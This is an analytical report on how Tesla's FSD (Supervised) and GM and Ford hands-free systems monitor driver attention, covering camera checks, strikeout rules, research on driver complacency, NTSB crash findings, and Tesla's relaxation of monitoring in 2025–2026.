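An ordinary camera can't capture the driver's face on an unlit road. Infrared LEDs light the face without dazzling the driver, because people can barely see infrared light, if at all. They also make the image less dependent on sunlight and street lamps.

An infrared LED leaves a small reflection on the eye, called a glint. The glint moves much less than the pupil when the eye turns, so software can use it as a reference point. *A Review of Driver Gaze Estimation and Application in Gaze Behavior Understanding* (2023) describes glints in head-mounted eye trackers, which have a camera close to each eye. A camera on the other side of the steering wheel captures a far smaller reflection.

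Infrared light also passes through many sunglasses. Ford's *Why am I seeing frequent “Watch the road” warnings* advises drivers to avoid sunglasses that are dark, reflective or block infrared. Singh attributed Tesla's early trouble with sunglasses to polarised lenses, but any lens that is dark enough will hide the eyes from a camera that relies on visible light.

Some Teslas with a cabin camera lack infrared lighting. Tesla North's *Tesla Model S Plaid Has In-Cabin Infrared LEDs, Possibly for Driver Monitoring* (2021) reported that the new Model S had it in June 2021. Three years later, one of the first owners to receive version 12.4.1 found that the camera check worked at night. According to Singh, cars without infrared lights could not use the check after dark, though Tesla offered to fit a suitable camera on request.

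Tesla's *Replace Interior Camera* (2025), a bulletin for service technicians, prescribes a new infrared camera for some Model S, Model X and Model Y cars from 2021 to 2023 because these cars are worse at detecting whether the driver is attentive in low light. Owners can't tell from the model year alone whether their car has the problem.

Tesla classifies the problem as "non-safety-related", presumably because the steering-wheel check takes over when the camera can't monitor the driver. But NHTSA's crash files suggest that the wheel check doesn't work well.

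Infrared lighting doesn't solve every problem with camera monitoring. Tesla's *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning*, which covers another feature that uses the cabin camera, lists sunrise, sunset, tunnels, masks and cosmetics among the things that can interfere with that feature. The infrared LEDs can also fail or get covered, and the car then warns that FSD is limited. Tessie's *APP_w361_cabinCameraLEDFault* puts the incidence of this alert at below 0.01%.

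### How Super Cruise and BlueCruise differ

General Motors and Ford were already using cameras to let people drive hands-free. Their systems are Level 2, like Tesla's, but have cameras in different positions and work on far fewer roads.

| | FSD (Supervised) 12.4 | GM Super Cruise | Ford BlueCruise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Above the rear-view mirror | On the steering column | On the steering column, in the instrument panel or elsewhere, depending on the model |
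| Infrared light | Some cars | Yes, from the steering wheel | Yes |
| Roads | Almost any, including city streets | Compatible mapped roads | Mapped controlled-access highways |
| If the camera can't see the driver | The wheel check returns | Super Cruise may switch off or refuse to start | Warnings, then the driver must take control |

A camera on the steering column is closer to the face and can frame it more tightly. If its image were also 1,280 pixels wide but covered only 40 cm, the same 10-degree turn of the eye would move the iris about seven pixels instead of two. It can also see up under the brim of a hat. But the driver's hands or a coffee cup can block it, and its view changes when the driver adjusts the column. GM tells technicians to rule out such causes before they repair anything. In *2025 Expedition/Navigator*, Ford attributes some unexpected "Watch the Road" warnings to column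 tilt or seat position, but also lists the camera's software as a possible cause.

Tesla's camera avoids the problem with the steering column and can see the driver's arms and a phone in the lap. But if it has to cover more of the cabin, the driver's eyes appear smaller in the image.

Super Cruise and BlueCruise work only on roads the manufacturer has mapped and approved. In 2022, GM TechLink's *Updated Super Cruise Driver Escalation and Lane Change Features* described a Super Cruise network of more than 200,000 miles in the United States and Canada, limited to roads separated from opposing traffic. GM has since enlarged the network to over 750,000 miles, according to *The Ease of a Hands-Free Drive*, a page by the dealer Nelson GM Fergus Falls. Ford's *Designed for Trust* (2026) puts BlueCruise's network at 130,000 miles, or 97% of the controlled-access highways in the two countries.

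How well a gaze check works depends on the road. A controlled-access highway has no crossroads or pedestrians, so an attentive driver mostly looks ahead and at the mirrors. In a city, the driver also has to look left and right at junctions and check for cyclists, so a strict limit on looking away will annoy careful drivers, while a lenient one will leave time to read a text message. Tesla has a harder monitoring problem than GM or Ford because it chose to let FSD drive almost anywhere.

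The systems also respond differently when the camera can't see the driver. GM TechLink's *Super Cruise Disengages or is Unavailable* explains that Super Cruise may switch off if the infrared LEDs on the wheel fail. A Tesla keeps driving and goes back to measuring torque on the steering wheel. This spares the driver a sudden handover because of a low sun, but the car keeps doing all the steering when it has the least information about the driver.

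GM also has a better way to confirm that a driver is holding the wheel. When Super Cruise tells the driver to take over, the light bar on the wheel flashes red until the car detects hands on two of several sensing areas around the rim. These areas respond to grip, so the driver doesn't have to pull the wheel to one side.

### How strikeouts add up

Drivers get a strikeout if they ignore the warnings through the final one. In version 12.4, as before, five strikeouts suspend the feature for about a week. Drivers don't get strikeouts for taking over, which Tesla calls expected in the release notes.

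Tesla had already eased the penalty before 2024. Suspensions used to last until Tesla cleared every driver's record, which could take from a few days to months, according to Armstrong's *Tesla Reduces FSD Beta 'Jail' Sentence*. Tesla then shortened the suspension to a week. But strikeouts short of the limit stayed on a driver's record until the driver reached the limit or Tesla cleared everyone's record, which it did about twice a year, according to Not Tesla App's *Tesla Releases FSD v12.4*.

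In version 12.4, Tesla began forgiving one strikeout for every seven days without a new one. Each new strikeout restarts the seven days. (By mid-2026 Tesla had halved the period to three and a half days.)

The limit for cars without a cabin camera is less clear. It had been three strikeouts, which Teslarati also found in Tesla's owner's manual. The 12.4 notes mention only a limit of five, and Not a Tesla App lists that text for every model, including older cars without a camera. Tesla may have raised the limit for those cars or left the exception out of the notes.

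Suppose that a driver has a Model Y without infrared lighting, starts with a clean record and uses FSD every day for three weeks.

| Day | What happens | Strikeouts on record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Looks at the centre screen too long, gets a warning and looks up | 0 |
| 2 | Reads messages through several warnings; FSD switches off for the trip | 1 |
| 5 | Does the same again | 2 |
| 12 | Completes seven clean days | 1 |
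| 13 | On a dark road the green dot goes out; ignores repeated wheel prompts | 2 |
| 17 | Watches a video on a phone through several warnings | 3 |
| 19 | Does the same again | 4 |
| 21 | Does the same again; Tesla suspends FSD for about a week | 5 |

This driver ignored the car's warnings to the end on six trips in three weeks. Under the old rule, the suspension would have started with the fifth strikeout, on day 19, but forgiveness delayed it by two days. Singh calculated that clearing all five strikeouts could take five weeks, so the driver may still have some on record after the suspension. Tesla doesn't say in the notes whether the suspended week counts as clean.

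The new rule makes more difference to a driver who gets strikeouts regularly but not too often. A driver who gets one every six days never has any forgiven and reaches five 24 days after the first. If the strikeouts come every eight days instead, each is forgiven before the next, and the driver could collect about 45 a year without a suspension. Under the old rule, that driver would have reached five 32 days after the first, unless Tesla had cleared the record before then.

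False alarms alone should rarely produce a strikeout, because a strikeout requires several ignored warnings. This weakens the argument for leniency, which is that the monitor makes mistakes and an attentive driver shouldn't lose the feature over a few false alarms spread across six months. Tesla also counts days rather than miles, so by the wording of the rule, a week in which the car isn't driven counts as a clean week. Forgiving strikeouts after a set number of clean supervised miles would require better evidence that the driver had changed.

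### Better evidence about the eyes, slower hands

The camera check meets the NTSB's objection to steering torque because it monitors where the driver is looking. It can also respond faster. In 2021, Cristovao's *Tesla adds Driver Monitoring System, DMS to Model 3 and Model Y* put the interval between wheel checks at about 30 to 60 seconds, long enough to read a message. A camera can detect a glance at a phone almost as soon as it begins. Drivers also no longer have to tug the wheel every minute or so, which risked switching FSD off by accident.

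With 12.4, drivers who took their hands off the wheel but watched the road no longer got a prompt. Tesla didn't officially allow this in 2024, and the 12.4 notes still told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel at all times. Tesla's *About Autopilot*, a manual page from spring 2025, describes the FSD features as "hands-on features". But people learn what a car requires more from its reminders than from its manual. By mid-2026, Tesla had replaced the manual's sentence about hands with an instruction to remain attentive and be ready to take over.

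Hands in the lap take longer to reach the wheel, and the driver loses that time at every error that calls for steering. The camera saves time only at errors that would otherwise have happened while the driver was looking away. On average, the exchange shortens the driver's reaction if:

*reduction in the share of time spent looking away × delay when looking away > extra time to reach the wheel*

If reaching the wheel takes an extra half second, and a driver who is looking away needs three seconds to look up and understand the situation, the camera has to reduce the share of time spent looking away by more than 17 percentage points to offset the delay. A drop from 25% to 5% would be enough, but a 10-point drop from 15% to 5% would fall short. These numbers are illustrative, but they show that the exchange doesn't clearly benefit drivers who were already fairly attentive.

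The average delay is a poor guide to crashes, however, because it combines short, often harmless delays with longer ones that often do harm. In over half of the frontal Autopilot crashes that NHTSA could time, the hazard was visible for at least five seconds. In such cases, a half-second delay would seldom decide the outcome, but a driver who looked at a phone the whole time would probably crash. Many of these drivers also needed to brake, and neither the steering-wheel check nor the cabin camera detects where the driver's feet are.

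A sudden swerve is the worst case for hands-free driving. At 65 mph, a car travels about 15 metres in half a second, which is far enough to leave its lane, and even a driver who is watching the road can't correct the steering until their hands reach the wheel.

The wheel check also kept drivers' hands on the wheel less reliably than the comparison implies. The driver in the Williston crash, for instance, seems to have hardly held it. Ending the wheel prompts changes almost nothing for a driver like that, but it leaves conscientious drivers worse off if they used to hold the wheel and now let go because they are no longer prompted.

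Version 12.4 probably improved the monitoring of drivers who let the camera see them, since prolonged inattention appears in many of the crash records. It did much less about drivers who didn't want to be monitored, because covering the lens brought back the torque check, which a weight on the wheel could still satisfy.

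## How drivers behave with attention reminders and hands-free systems

Since version 12.4, Tesla drivers have had to watch the road, rather than tug the wheel, to avoid a reminder. Whether this makes them supervise better depends on how they adapt. Several teams have studied adaptation since 2021 by filming drivers on public roads, often for weeks. Most of the cars checked attention by measuring torque on the steering wheel, and none ran FSD with the camera check. The studies are therefore better evidence of how people adapt to monitoring than of how attentive FSD drivers are today.

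### Where drivers look with Autopilot on

*A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* (Morando, Gershon and colleagues, 2021) compared drivers' glances just before and just after 290 occasions when Tesla owners switched Autopilot off on the highway without any emergency. With Autopilot on, drivers looked away from the road for longer at a time. Their most frequent and longest glances away were towards the lap or the centre screen and were unrelated to driving, and 22% of these lasted more than two seconds. NHTSA's guidelines for in-car electronics treat two seconds as the longest acceptable glance.

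CleanTechnica's *MIT study on Tesla Autopilot users highlights eye patterns* (2021) objected to headlines claiming that Autopilot makes every driver inattentive. The objection is fair, since the researchers measured where people looked, and a longer glance at the screen on an empty highway may be harmless while the car is steering. The moments they chose could also exaggerate the difference between driving with and without Autopilot, because drivers often switch it off when they are about to do something, such as take an exit, and would watch the road more closely then anyway.

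The same team's *Visual attention and steering wheel control* partly addresses this problem, because it also covers the steady stretches between switching Autopilot on and off. The researchers filmed 16 Tesla owners in free-flowing highway traffic. Immediately after the owners switched Autopilot on, glances down and at the centre screen rose above 18%, and the proportion of hands-free driving rose by 32%. Complacency took about 20 minutes to develop in the classic laboratory experiment, but these owners already knew Autopilot and seem to have started each stretch with trust built up on earlier trips.

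*How Do Drivers Self-Regulate their Secondary Task Engagements?* (2022) found similar behaviour in 10,139 sequences of real driving. The average glance at the touchscreen was 12% longer when the car assisted with speed or steering, and 20% longer when it assisted with both.

### Four weeks with a Volvo

To see how drivers change with experience, IIHS and MIT lent people a Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist, which keeps the car in its lane and at a distance from the car ahead. Drivers are supposed to keep their hands on the wheel, and the system checks this with a torque sensor. In the first trial, published in 2021, ten people each drove the car for four weeks. In the last two weeks, but not before, they were more likely to handle a device or let go of the wheel with Pilot Assist on than when driving by hand.

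In *Rinse and repeat* (2024), Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues repeated the analysis with that group (A) and two new ones (B and C), 29 people in all. Analysts watched video of highway driving and noted when drivers were using a phone or the car's controls, eating, grooming or handling something else. The table gives the share of driving time spent on these activities.

| Group | By hand, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | By hand, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
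|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% |
| B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% |

Drivers in groups A and B were cautious at first and multitasked less with Pilot Assist than without it. By the second half of the month, their multitasking with Pilot Assist had more than tripled. Drivers in group C multitasked about a third of the time from the start.

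Several things could explain why group C was different. Volvo had updated Pilot Assist by then, so it kept steering on stretches where it used to stop steering. The researchers had also changed the training to stress the system's benefits instead of its limits. And group C drove more than twice as much as either of the other groups. In IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*, Ian Reagan said the team could not be sure that the software changes were responsible, but that all three groups were more distracted when using the technology.

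Some of these percentages come from very little driving. Group B used Pilot Assist for only about 0.6 hours of the analysed video in the last two weeks, so its 24.7% amounts to about nine minutes. Nearly all of that was eating, drinking, grooming or the like, and one or two meals could account for it. Group B's use of phones and screens with Pilot Assist fell. Group C's figures are more reliable because they cover nearly 26 hours with Pilot Assist, but the difference from driving by hand was statistically significant only in the first two weeks.

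The trial recorded what drivers were doing but not where they were looking, and someone drinking coffee can still watch the road. Drivers also chose when to use Pilot Assist, so some may have turned it on because they wanted to eat, rather than eating because it was on. In surveys, owners of such cars say that doing other things is safer with the system on than when driving by hand. If drivers were only saving these activities for safer moments, they should have become less distracted when driving by hand, but those in groups A and C became more distracted.

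NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) summarises a later study in which Reagan's team compared successive versions of one manufacturer's system. Drivers did considerably more non-driving tasks with the newer version, which could steer for longer without interruption. The study comes fairly close to testing the automation paradox on the road, although it measured distraction rather than missed errors.

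### What reminders taught 14 Autopilot drivers

The IIHS and MIT researchers also studied the reminders themselves in *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024). They gave 14 people who had never used partial automation a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month each, after 90 minutes of training. Autopilot checked the drivers' attention using steering-wheel torque rather than a camera, and also accepted a turn of the scroll wheels on the steering wheel as a sign that the driver was present.

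The reminders escalated in Autopilot's usual steps, from a silent message to tones, and finally to a slowdown and a lockout for the rest of the trip. The silent stage lasted about 15 seconds at most, and louder warnings followed within another 10 seconds. Sometimes the car skipped a stage or escalated sooner.

The drivers covered 12,161 miles on Autopilot and received 3,858 reminders, about one every three miles. They ended 98% of the reminders at the silent stage. The rates, times and percentages changed over the month as follows:

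| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders that ended at the silent stage, per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Reminders that escalated, per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Lockouts, all drivers together | 9 | 1 |
| Length of a reminder that ended at the silent stage | 3.45 s | 3.08 s |
| Time for a driver with both hands off to touch the wheel | 2.77 s | 2.81 s |
| Reminders that began with a hand already on the wheel | 80% | 43% |

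The last row shows how often the torque check missed a hand on the wheel. In the first week, four out of five reminders went to people who already had a hand on the wheel, as Tesla required. Such drivers learn that they have to nudge the wheel, not just hold it, to prevent reminders. This may be one reason so many stopped holding it, though growing trust in the car would have had the same effect.

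The reminders also drew drivers' eyes away from the road. In the ten seconds before a silent reminder, drivers spent about 77% of the time looking at the road or the mirrors. This fell to 56% while the message was showing, because they looked at the screen. In the ten seconds afterwards it was 74%, so drivers did not watch the road more than they had before the reminder. The loss was small, since most of these reminders lasted only about three seconds.

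Four of the 14 drivers were locked out of Autopilot a total of 16 times, and one of them accounted for 12 of those lockouts. Two drivers tried to switch Autopilot back on within two seconds of a lockout because they had either missed the message or not understood it. Lockouts became rarer each week, and Mueller and colleagues concluded that they deter people prone to long lapses. That conclusion is plausible, but it depends heavily on the driver with 12 lockouts, and the study had no comparison group without lockouts.

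### More attention, or better timing?

Drivers may receive fewer escalated warnings because they have become more attentive, or because they have learned how long they have before the warnings escalate. A manufacturer that counted only strikeouts would conclude in either case that its drivers had become more attentive. Earlier research had found that people learn this timing after fairly short exposure to a system, and Mueller and colleagues expected to find the same.

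Three changes suggest that the 14 drivers became less attentive. First-stage reminders became more frequent. Drivers who let go of the wheel after a reminder did so about a second sooner in week 4 than in week 1. In the seconds around each reminder, the share of time spent on phones, food, conversation and other unrelated activities rose by nine percentage points.

Changes in where drivers looked are harder to interpret. Around the reminders, glances at the lap and other places off the road rose by nine points, but glances at the centre screen fell by eight, so time spent watching the road hardly changed. Drivers may have no longer needed to read the message and looked somewhere else in the cabin instead.

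Multiplying the rates in the table by the average lengths of the reminders shows that drivers had a reminder in progress for about 16 minutes per 1,000 miles in week 1 and about 17 minutes in week 4. Reminders became more frequent but shorter, and the time in reminders that escalated fell from 66 seconds to 24 seconds per 1,000 miles.

That swap probably has some value, because a driver who responds within three seconds has more chance of catching an error than one who needs 15 seconds and a loud tone. These drivers learned from the reminders to avoid very long lapses, but they don't appear to have learned to supervise the car between reminders. In IIHS's announcement of the study, its president, David Harkey, blamed what drivers are taught more than the drivers themselves. He said that drivers who learn that "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds" will do exactly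 that.

These findings cover only the ten seconds before and after each reminder, so drivers could have become more attentive between reminders, although the rising number of reminders makes this unlikely. About a third of the silent reminders had no usable glance data, often because of darkness or sunglasses. The participants were new to both the car and Autopilot, and a month may be too short for their habits to settle.

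Drivers would probably also look for the least they can do to satisfy a camera, since that urge has little to do with the type of sensor. The result could still be better, because satisfying a camera requires looking at the road, which gives the driver at least some chance of noticing a hazard. That chance depends on how long the driver has to look.

### What Tesla drivers told interviewers

Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues (2023) interviewed 103 Tesla users for *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta*. Users described becoming complacent with Autopilot as they gained experience, and relaxing their eyes, hands and feet. Some let their minds wander, some had hung weights on the wheel, and some had fallen asleep.

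The interviewed drivers described relaxed supervision with Autopilot, but they found supervising FSD Beta stressful and more work than driving by hand. It made so many mistakes on city streets that they had to be ready to step in at any moment. Similarly, in the MIT study of Autopilot, drivers were vigilant and problems were frequent. If the mistakes kept FSD Beta users alert, drivers may relax when supervising a version that rarely makes them. But city streets demand more attention than highways regardless of the software, and the interviews can't show how much of the drivers' alertness came from the road and how much from FSD Beta's mistakes.

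*Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023) draws on interviews with Tesla users to examine takeovers. Many people switched the system off before it had done anything wrong because they expected it to fail. They also did so when a passenger was uneasy, or when the car's behaviour annoyed them or embarrassed them in front of other drivers. Counts of interventions are hard to interpret partly because a takeover does not always mean the driver has caught an error.

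People who volunteer for an interview about their Tesla are probably more enthusiastic than most owners, and they can report only what they remember and are willing to admit. The 103 interviews therefore can't show how common sleeping at the wheel is, but they do establish that drivers did these things while the torque check was working as Tesla had designed it.

### Taking over with the hands off the wheel

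The best road measurement of how quickly drivers take over steering comes from an MIT study of GM's Super Cruise. MIT lent 14 people a Cadillac CT6 each for a month and recorded 265 times when Super Cruise switched itself off. Drivers took over after an average of 2.4 seconds if their hands were off the wheel and 1.8 seconds if at least one hand was on it.

The 0.6-second difference is slightly more than the half second assumed in the illustration of the trade-off between eyes and hands. With the other assumptions unchanged, the camera would have to cut the share of time drivers spend looking away by 20 percentage points rather than 17 to make up for it.

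Super Cruise alerted those drivers when it was switching off. If FSD doesn't detect an error, drivers may take much longer to notice it than to move their hands to the wheel. The drivers also chose when to let go, most likely on easy stretches, so the comparison wasn't controlled. The figures are probably a fair guide to the extra time drivers need to return their hands to the wheel, but a poor guide to total takeover time.

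Drivers were no quicker with their hands in the Model 3 trial, taking an average of 2.6 seconds to touch the wheel after a reminder began. The reminder was a silent message about their hands, and no danger was in sight, so the delay shows how casually people treat a reminder rather than how fast they can move.

Simulators allow a proper comparison because every driver can face the same hazard. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator study, found that drivers reacted later with hands-off automation than when driving by hand. Because their hands were off the wheel, the delay includes both the time to reach it and any attention they lost when they stopped driving. Drivers in a simulator also don't fear a real crash, so the results are more useful for comparing conditions than for predicting how many seconds a driver will need on the road.

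### Two fatal crashes with BlueCruise

Drivers using hands-free systems have crashed while a camera was monitoring them. The NTSB's March 2026 report covers two such crashes from early 2024, each involving a 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E with BlueCruise in hands-free mode. Each car was traveling at more than 70 mph at night when it hit stationary vehicles in its lane. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered. Three people in the other vehicles died.

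Both drivers had to brake themselves. Above 65 mph, Ford's cruise control ignored vehicles it had never detected moving, because Ford wanted to avoid sudden braking for signs and bridges. The owner's manual did not mention this. Like the Volvo drivers on the test track, both were in cars that handled ordinary traffic well but would not respond to the obstacle ahead.

In San Antonio, the driver was looking at the centre screen, probably at the navigation. The monitor recorded his last five seconds:

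- 1.4 seconds at the screen, then 0.4 at the road
- 1.6 seconds at the screen, then 0.4 at the road
- 1 second at the screen, then 0.2 at the road

Ford's system classified a driver as distracted after five continuous seconds of looking away, and the count restarted each time the driver glanced up. The system therefore classified him as attentive, though he had spent four of the five seconds looking at the screen. The NTSB estimated that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds.

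Nothing suggests he was timing his glances to avoid alerts. People who read a screen while driving tend to look up now and then anyway. But a driver who learned the rule could look away for 4.9 seconds, look up for 0.4 seconds and repeat, keeping their eyes off the road 92% of the time without an alert. The camera check would then have the same flaw as the torque check, because a driver could satisfy it with a brief glance, just as they can satisfy the torque check with a tug on the wheel.

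Designers can fix much of this by changing what resets the timer. Euro NCAP, a European programme that rates the safety of new cars, also tests for repeated glances. It counts a driver as distracted after they have looked away from the road for a total of ten seconds within 30 seconds, and the count resets only when they look back at the road for at least two seconds. Such a rule would probably have produced more alerts in San Antonio. They might not have helped, because the driver had received two alerts in the half-minute before the crash, the second only eight seconds before it, and had gone back to looking at the screen.

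In Philadelphia, the driver was facing forward with her eyes open for the last five seconds. The monitor's single photograph shows her holding a rectangular object, probably her phone, at the top of the steering wheel. When investigators had a man sit in the same position in another Mach-E and look at a phone there, the system consistently recorded him as looking through the windscreen. Its camera is on the steering column, so it couldn't see what was between his eyes and the road. Tesla's higher camera may avoid this mistake.

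The NTSB concluded that overreliance on automation contributed to both crashes. That is convincing for San Antonio, where a sober man kept reading a screen at 75 mph after two warnings. It is harder to judge for Philadelphia, where the driver was impaired by alcohol, possibly made worse by cannabis, and was driving 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone. She might well have crashed without BlueCruise. Two crashes are also not enough to estimate how often such crashes happen or how many BlueCruise prevented.

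The investigation shows that a camera can miss a driver's inattention, but it gives little reason to go back to checking only steering-wheel torque. The NTSB called Ford's combination of gaze monitoring and torque sensing an improvement on torque sensing alone. In these crashes, a hand on the wheel would hardly have helped a driver who never saw the obstacle.

### Does partial automation prevent crashes?

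IIHS and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), studied whether partial automation prevents crashes, a benefit that could outweigh the crashes caused by distraction. They looked at Nissan Rogues from 2017–19 and BMW and Mini cars from 2013–17, some of which had partial automation. In HLDI's analysis of insurance claims, cars with automatic emergency braking had fewer claims for damage to other vehicles, but adding partial automation brought no further significant reduction, according to IIHS (2024).

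Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, used police reports from 17 US states because insurance claims include many minor bumps in car parks, where nobody uses lane centring. She counted only crashes in which the car ran into the vehicle ahead or drifted out of its lane, which partial automation might prevent, and she looked at highways separately.

The initial Nissan results suggested that ProPILOT Assist helped prevent crashes. Compared with Rogues that had no crash-avoidance features, front-to-rear crashes were 49% less frequent in those with automatic emergency braking, 54% less frequent in those that also had adaptive cruise control, and 62% less frequent in those with the full ProPILOT Assist system. That would mean about 17% fewer crashes with the full system than with braking and cruise control alone.

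But the advantage was just as large on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less, where drivers would seldom have had ProPILOT Assist on, so something else about these cars or their owners was probably responsible. Headlights may be part of the explanation, because Rogues with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have the better lights and the difference in crash rates was greatest in the dark. For the BMWs, Cicchino found no significant effect on lane-departure crashes.

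She found no convincing evidence that partial automation prevents crashes, and concluded that it should be considered a convenience until such evidence is found. The Super Cruise research she reviews is consistent with this. Cadillac drivers braked hard less often with the system on than when driving by hand in comparable conditions, but highway crash rates did not differ meaningfully between GM cars with and without Super Cruise.

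The studies don't show that partial automation causes crashes either. If drivers were as distracted as the Volvo trial suggests, and distraction were as dangerous as in manual driving, we might expect more crashes in the records. Perhaps the car's steadier driving makes up for the distraction, or drivers pick harmless moments to look away. Owners may also have used the systems too little for any effect to show. The records list what equipment a car had, not whether it was on. If drivers used a system for a fifth of their highway miles and it halved their crash rate in those miles, their overall highway crash rate would fall by only 10%. A harmful effect would be diluted in the same way.

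The Nissan and BMW systems required hands on the wheel and did little more than keep the car in its lane and at a distance from the car ahead, so their crash record doesn't show whether FSD (Supervised) prevents crashes. Drivers can use FSD on almost every mile, which should make its effect easier to detect. But Cicchino's analysis would be difficult to repeat for FSD, because she looked up each car's equipment from its identification number. That number wouldn't show whether a Tesla had FSD at a given time, since owners can subscribe one month and cancel the next.

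## Fewer reminders in FSD 13 and 14, late 2024 to mid-2026

Tesla began to relax the camera check in spring 2025, about a year after introducing it. The evidence of what changed comes from release notes, remarks by Elon Musk and his executives, and reports from owners who tried out the car, and these sources often conflict.

### An unannounced change in version 13

Many drivers found the camera check in version 13, released in late 2024, too strict about looking at the centre screen. Singh, in *Tesla Confirms Reduced Driver Monitoring on FSD v13.2.9*, describes drivers who got a warning for glancing at the screen to change a song or add a stop, and who risked a strikeout if they kept doing it. The car let them look away while it waited at a red light.

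In April 2025, an analyst asked Musk how Tesla might price a version of FSD that needs no supervision. According to Rev's transcript, *Tesla Q1 2025 Earnings Call*, Musk called being able to read text messages a "key break point" and said that the car's attention requirement "reduces the value somewhat". He said Tesla would relax the requirement a little every few weeks or every month, and that the driver would eventually be able to sleep. He gave no safety figure that the car would have to reach before each step.

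Tesla made the next change within weeks, in version 13.2.9. A few days before the release, an owner known as Mike P had complained on X about the warnings, and Musk had replied "You're right". Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's self-driving software, confirmed that the update loosened the camera check. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla eases driver monitoring system in latest FSD update* reports that he called the change "much needed" and that the car had become less sensitive to brief glances away from the road. Tesla didn't mention the change in the release notes. An editor's note in Not Tesla App's *Update 2025.14.6 (FSD 12.6.4 & 13.2.9)* marks the notes for most cars with Tesla's newer computer as unchanged from the previous version.

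Allowing a quick look at the map is probably the easiest change to defend, since people also glance at the map when they drive by hand. Making the change without announcing it is harder to defend, because a driver who used to get a warning after a few seconds and now gets none may conclude that the look was safe, when Tesla only moved the limit. Researchers also can't compare drivers before and after a change if they don't know when it happened.

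### Musk's statements on texting

Before version 14 arrived in October 2025, Musk promised that it would "nag the driver much less", according to Teslarati's *Tesla scales back driver monitoring with latest Full Self-Driving release*. At Tesla's shareholder meeting in November, he called texting at the wheel "kind of a killer app" and the car "a little strict" about eyes on the road, Sherwood News reported. He said that Tesla would look closely at the safety statistics, and that in the next month or two it would "allow you to text and drive essentially".

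On 4 December an owner posted on X that version 14 had given no warning when they looked at their phone, and asked whether drivers could now text. Musk replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes." He didn't explain which traffic conditions he meant or what the safety statistics had shown. Jalopnik's *Elon Musk Tells Tesla Owners To Text And Drive* (2025) points out that Montana is the only state without a statewide ban on texting at the wheel, and that many local governments there ban it themselves. Fortune (2025) reported that safety experts considered what he suggested illegal. NHTSA later asked Tesla about the post.

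A limit that depends on traffic makes some sense. In a queue moving at 8 km/h, the car travels about 11 metres while the driver looks away for five seconds, and a mistake will probably only damage a bumper. But the same software that makes the driving errors also assesses the traffic. If it fails to detect a lorry stopped in the lane ahead, it may also classify the road as quiet and let the driver look away for longer, just when they need to see the lorry.

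### One driver's phone test

A Teslarati writer tested how much phone use version 14.2.1 would allow, either the day after Musk's reply or soon after it. According to Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v14.2.1 texting and driving*, he held his phone and read social media posts on three kinds of road, for no more than a minute at a time. On local roads he looked down for up to five seconds, glanced up, and looked down again. On the highway he looked down for up to seven seconds, with no other car directly in front.

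He got no alert on a nearly empty local road or in moderate traffic, including while stopped at a light. He got an alert on the highway and put the phone away.

At 105 km/h (about 65 mph), a car covers about 146 metres in five seconds and 204 metres in seven. In many of the frontal Autopilot crashes that NHTSA analysed, the driver had less time than that between the hazard coming into view and the impact.

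This was one driver's trial, with at most about three minutes of phone use. The alert seems to fit Musk's remark about traffic, since the writer had picked the highway as his most congested road. But the speed, the type of road and the length of his looks away changed along with the traffic, so any of them could have triggered it. His glances at the road may also have reset a timer, as they did in the Ford in San Antonio. Under Euro NCAP's rule, which adds up the time spent looking away, two five-second looks with a quick glance at the road between them would already have counted as distraction.

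He remembered version 13 as stricter, and thought that looking out of a side window for about as long used to trigger a reminder. He did not measure this, but his recollection agrees with what other owners reported.

### Version 14.3.3 and the streak counter

According to Teslarati, owners began to report far fewer reminders in version 14.3.3 in May 2026, and Musk confirmed that Tesla had intended the change. The Miami Herald described the monitoring as more relaxed, especially in the Standard speed profile.

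Tesla's release notes, by contrast, list improved "driver monitoring system sensitivity", with better eye tracking. A more sensitive monitor should detect more inattention and so give more reminders. Reminders could still have become less frequent if better eye tracking removed false alarms while a longer limit let more real inattention pass. An owner who notices fewer reminders can't tell which of these changes is responsible, and only the removal of false alarms is a clear improvement.

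Teslarati reports that in its writer's next test, in late May, he scrolled through his phone for about 80 seconds in the Standard profile without an alert. This is some evidence of a longer limit. A reduction in false alarms can't explain the missing alert, because he was looking at his phone. At 105 km/h, the car would have covered 2.3 km in that time.

On 3 June he tried a newer build in the faster profiles. In Hurry, he browsed music on the centre screen for about 31 seconds before the first reminder. In Mad Max, the fastest, reminders came sooner, and he got two while adjusting the navigation. He had mostly stopped using the phone for these tests because critics had rightly said it was dangerous, and it is illegal in Pennsylvania. The Hurry test differed from the 80-second test in build, profile and what he was looking at, so the gap between 80 and 31 seconds can't be attributed to the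 profile alone.

Tesla made the faster profiles less strict in version 15. A shorter limit would make more sense in those profiles, because the car travels farther during each glance away and changes lanes more often.

According to the release notes that Tessie reproduces, version 14.3.3 also added a counter that shows drivers how far they have travelled in FSD without an intervention, and Tesla's Self-Driving app shows their longest streak.

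A streak is poor evidence of how reliable the car is. Suppose one car makes a dangerous error every 10,000 miles on average and another every 2,000. The first has about a 90% chance of getting through 1,000 miles without an error, and the second has about a 61% chance. A driver with a 1,000-mile streak could easily own either car, although one makes dangerous errors five times as often as the other.

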